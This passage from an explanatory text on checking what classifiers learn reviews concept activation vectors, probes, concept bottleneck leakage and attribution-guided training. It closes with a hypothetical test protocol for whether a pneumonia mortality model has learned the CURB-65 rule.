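3. For each image of a class, compute ∇h(z) · v, the rate at which the class output h changes when the activations move along v.
4. The TCAV score is the share of images for which this rate is positive. A random direction should give 0.5.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that the score can change with the choice of random images. The score also depends on the layer. If only a linear step remains between the layer and the output, the gradient is the same for every image, so the score is always 0 or 1. Rahman and colleagues had this problem, and TCAV identified the correct feature in only 11 of their 16 test classifiers.

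A probe can be accurate without having found the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained a probe to detect a concept such as "horse" and collected its false positives, the images without horses that it classified as horses. They then trained a second probe with these images as its only positive examples. Across 148 concepts, the second probes classified real examples with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. Much of an ordinary probe's accuracy may therefore come from detecting things that tend to appear with the concept.

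A probe may correctly detect a concept that plays no part in the model's prediction. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found that language models encoded sentence properties that their task didn't require, including some that the researchers had distributed at random.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed the same for skin cancer in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a network on images without any microscope-lens artefact, so it could not have learned to use the artefact as a shortcut. Then they audited it on images where the artefact often accompanied melanoma. A probe attributed up to 12% of the total importance to the artefact, and this share rose as the artefact and melanoma became more strongly correlated in the audit images. CAVs also flagged the artefact.

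Their own method divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the outcome together. In the clean network, it assigned less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the artefact. In networks trained with the artefact, the artefact's share of the final output reached as much as 43%. Both kinds of network represented the artefact in their early layers, but the clean one filtered it out in later layers. The method assigns variation shared by several concepts to the strongest of them, so it could overlook a weaker concept that the network also uses.

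Researchers can also test how a concept affects a model's behaviour by erasing it and seeing what changes. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) removed most of the demographic information that a linear probe could read from chest X-ray models. This narrowed the differences between age groups in missed diagnoses, but made it no harder to tell whether a patient's image had been in the training data.

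In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network predicts a value for each concept, and a second part predicts the diagnosis from these values alone. If the second part is simple, we can see how it combines the concepts, which is evidence for premise 5 that a ranking can't provide.

However, the values may contain information beyond the concepts they are named after. Suppose the output for "irregular pigmentation" is 0.91 for images from one hospital and 0.93 for images from another. A dermatologist would read both as "yes", but the second part of the model can use the difference to identify the hospital. Researchers call this leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures it by how much the model's accuracy exceeds that of the best predictor that uses only the true concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some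 designs also have a side channel that bypasses the concepts.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two tests for leakage. Shuffling the concepts should reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones should not lower accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply in one of the four designs.

### Training models to agree with experts

If experts can mark the right region of an image, developers can train a network to concentrate its attributions there. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether this training also changes how the network decides. They pasted pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and trained networks to recognise ten kinds of garment. The garment's outline stood in for a person's marking.

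The researchers added three kinds of shortcut to the images: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background that went with the garment, and a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut indicated the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In the decisive test, it matched the class only by chance. Networks without guidance had clearly used the shortcuts, because a stronger link between shortcut and class in training raised their accuracy on test images that kept the link and lowered it on those that didn't.

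The researchers compared four additions to training. Two act on the attribution map and two on the images:

- Penalise attributions outside the garment.
- Reward similarity between the attribution map and the garment's outline.
- Train on copies that show only the garment.
- Train on copies with the garment covered, and penalise confident answers on them.

The two additions that act on the map raised the share of attribution inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy under changed shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Changing the images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, mainly through the copies that show only the garment. The 1.6-point figure is on the high side, because the researchers chose the strength of each addition by its accuracy on this same test.

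They also showed the networks only the garment or only the shortcut. Training on garment-only copies clearly shifted the networks' reliance towards the garment when the shortcut was a square or a strongly linked background. The effect was weaker for the tint, which also colours the garment. A second type of network gave similar results.

The gains in agreement were clearest for maps computed from gradients, like the one used in training, and weaker for SHAP and LIME. Faithfulness did not consistently rise with agreement or accuracy. Dembinsky and colleagues measured it by blanking out parts of the image in order of score, once starting from the highest and once from the lowest, and comparing how quickly the prediction changed. With strongly linked backgrounds, the garment-only copies improved accuracy and reliance on the garment, but all six attribution methods became less faithful. The map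 of an unguided network could be very faithful because it highlighted the coloured square.

Behaviour may have changed little partly because the penalty applied to the share of attribution outside the garment. If a network's sensitivity is 10 to both the garment and the square, half of the attribution lies outside the garment. If sensitivity to the garment then rises to 90, the outside share falls to a tenth, but the network responds to the square as strongly as before.

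Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalised the sensitivity itself and got much larger gains. An older method adds the squared gradient in the irrelevant region to the training loss, but only at the training image. Their version looks for the change ξ within that region that makes the gradient there largest, and penalises the result:

loss = prediction error + λ · max over ξ of ‖gradient in the irrelevant region at x + ξ‖.

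If that maximum is close to zero, changing the irrelevant region within the allowed range can hardly affect the output. The penalty therefore restricts the network's behaviour as well as its map. The table gives each model's accuracy in the group of cases where it did worst.

| Dataset | No guidance | Older penalty | Best of three robust versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, planted clue | 22% | 85% | 95% |
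| Skin images, planted clue | 48% | 68% | 78% |
| Film reviews, planted clue | 0.1% | 65% | 83% |
| Skin cancer (ISIC) | 52% | 63% | 78% |
| Plants | 53% | 65% | 82% |

On a sixth dataset, of everyday photographs, relative sensitivity to the relevant regions rose from 48 to 69 with no loss of accuracy. These gains are not directly comparable with those of Dembinsky and colleagues, whose averages include weak shortcuts and tints. But they show that expert guidance can change a classifier's behaviour, and the evidence is accuracy on difficult cases rather than agreement between maps and experts.

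In the prostate cancer study, Vallon and colleagues also used expert guidance, retraining their model so that predicted survival could not rise as any of the nine features increased. The AUC remained 0.77, and the constraints improved accuracy only when the training set had 100 or 200 patients. The researchers attribute the original model's conflict with clinical experience mainly to underspecification, meaning that equally accurate models can behave differently. Noise or selection in the data may also have contributed.

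The constrained model agrees with clinicians by design, so this agreement doesn't show that the data support their expectations. But the data do support them, because accuracy fell at every training set size when the researchers forced the nine effects in the opposite direction.

Six clinicians compared SHAP charts from constrained and unconstrained models for 216 patients. They preferred the constrained model in 47.7% of cases, no better than chance, although they chose it more often when the charts differed more.

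### A protocol for one classifier

Suppose a hospital trains boosted trees to predict which pneumonia patients will die within 30 days, using 30 features from 10,000 patients. The developers want to claim that the model has learned CURB-65, a rule that gives one point each for confusion, urea above 7 mmol/L, at least 30 breaths a minute, low blood pressure, and age 65 or over. Three or more points indicate a high risk of death. The model's AUC is 0.84, and the rule's AUC in these data is 0.75. The rule doesn't define the outcome, so the model won't necessarily match it.

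Before anyone trains the model, three specialists separately write down which features should matter, in which direction and at what threshold. They also list features that should not matter, such as the hour of the blood test. If they can't agree on the rule, there is no claim to test. The developers then set the pass marks in the last column.

| Test | Hypothetical result | Result that counts against the claim |
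| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank the features in 20 models with different seeds and patient samples | At least four of the five criteria are in the top five in 18 models | Fewer than 15 models |
| Remove the hour of the test and other suspect features, then retrain | AUC falls to 0.83 | AUC below 0.80 |
| Raise each patient's urea from 3 to 15, with related kidney values adjusted to match | Risk rises in 96% of patients, most steeply between 6 and 9 | Risk falls in over 10% of patients, or there is no steep rise near 7 |
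| Add the other criteria one at a time | Risk rises with each added point | Risk stops rising once one criterion is present |
| Add a history of asthma | Risk stays level or rises | Risk falls |
| Compare 60 pairs: one patient with three or more points and an afternoon blood test, one with at most one point and a test at 4 am | The first patient gets the higher risk in 54 pairs | Fewer than 48 pairs |
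| Apply the unchanged model at a hospital that draws blood at fixed hours | AUC is 0.80, against 0.74 for CURB-65 | The model's AUC is no higher than the rule's |

A random ranking would put four of the five criteria in the top five about once in 1,100 tries. The developers should also rank the features from the data alone. If that ranking passes too, the first row adds little evidence that the classifier has learned expert knowledge.

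The edits need controls like those of Rahman and colleagues. The developers train one model to predict which patients have three or more points, and another on data in which the death labels are shuffled among patients. If the edits don't recover the rule from the first model, the real model could fail the test even if it had learned the rule. Passing the test isn't evidence that the real model learned the rule if the second model responds just as strongly to the edits.

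In the paired test, a model that follows the hour would fail even if it predicted deaths well, because the claim is about CURB-65. At the new hospital, the developers first check that both sites record deaths in the same way. If the AUCs of both the model and CURB-65 drop sharply there, the patients or the records probably differ, and the result doesn't count against the model alone.

The asthma edit can catch a problem that testing at a new hospital could miss. If doctors there treat asthmatics with the same urgency, a model that has learned the misleading link between asthma and survival will be as accurate as before, but it will still fail the edit test.
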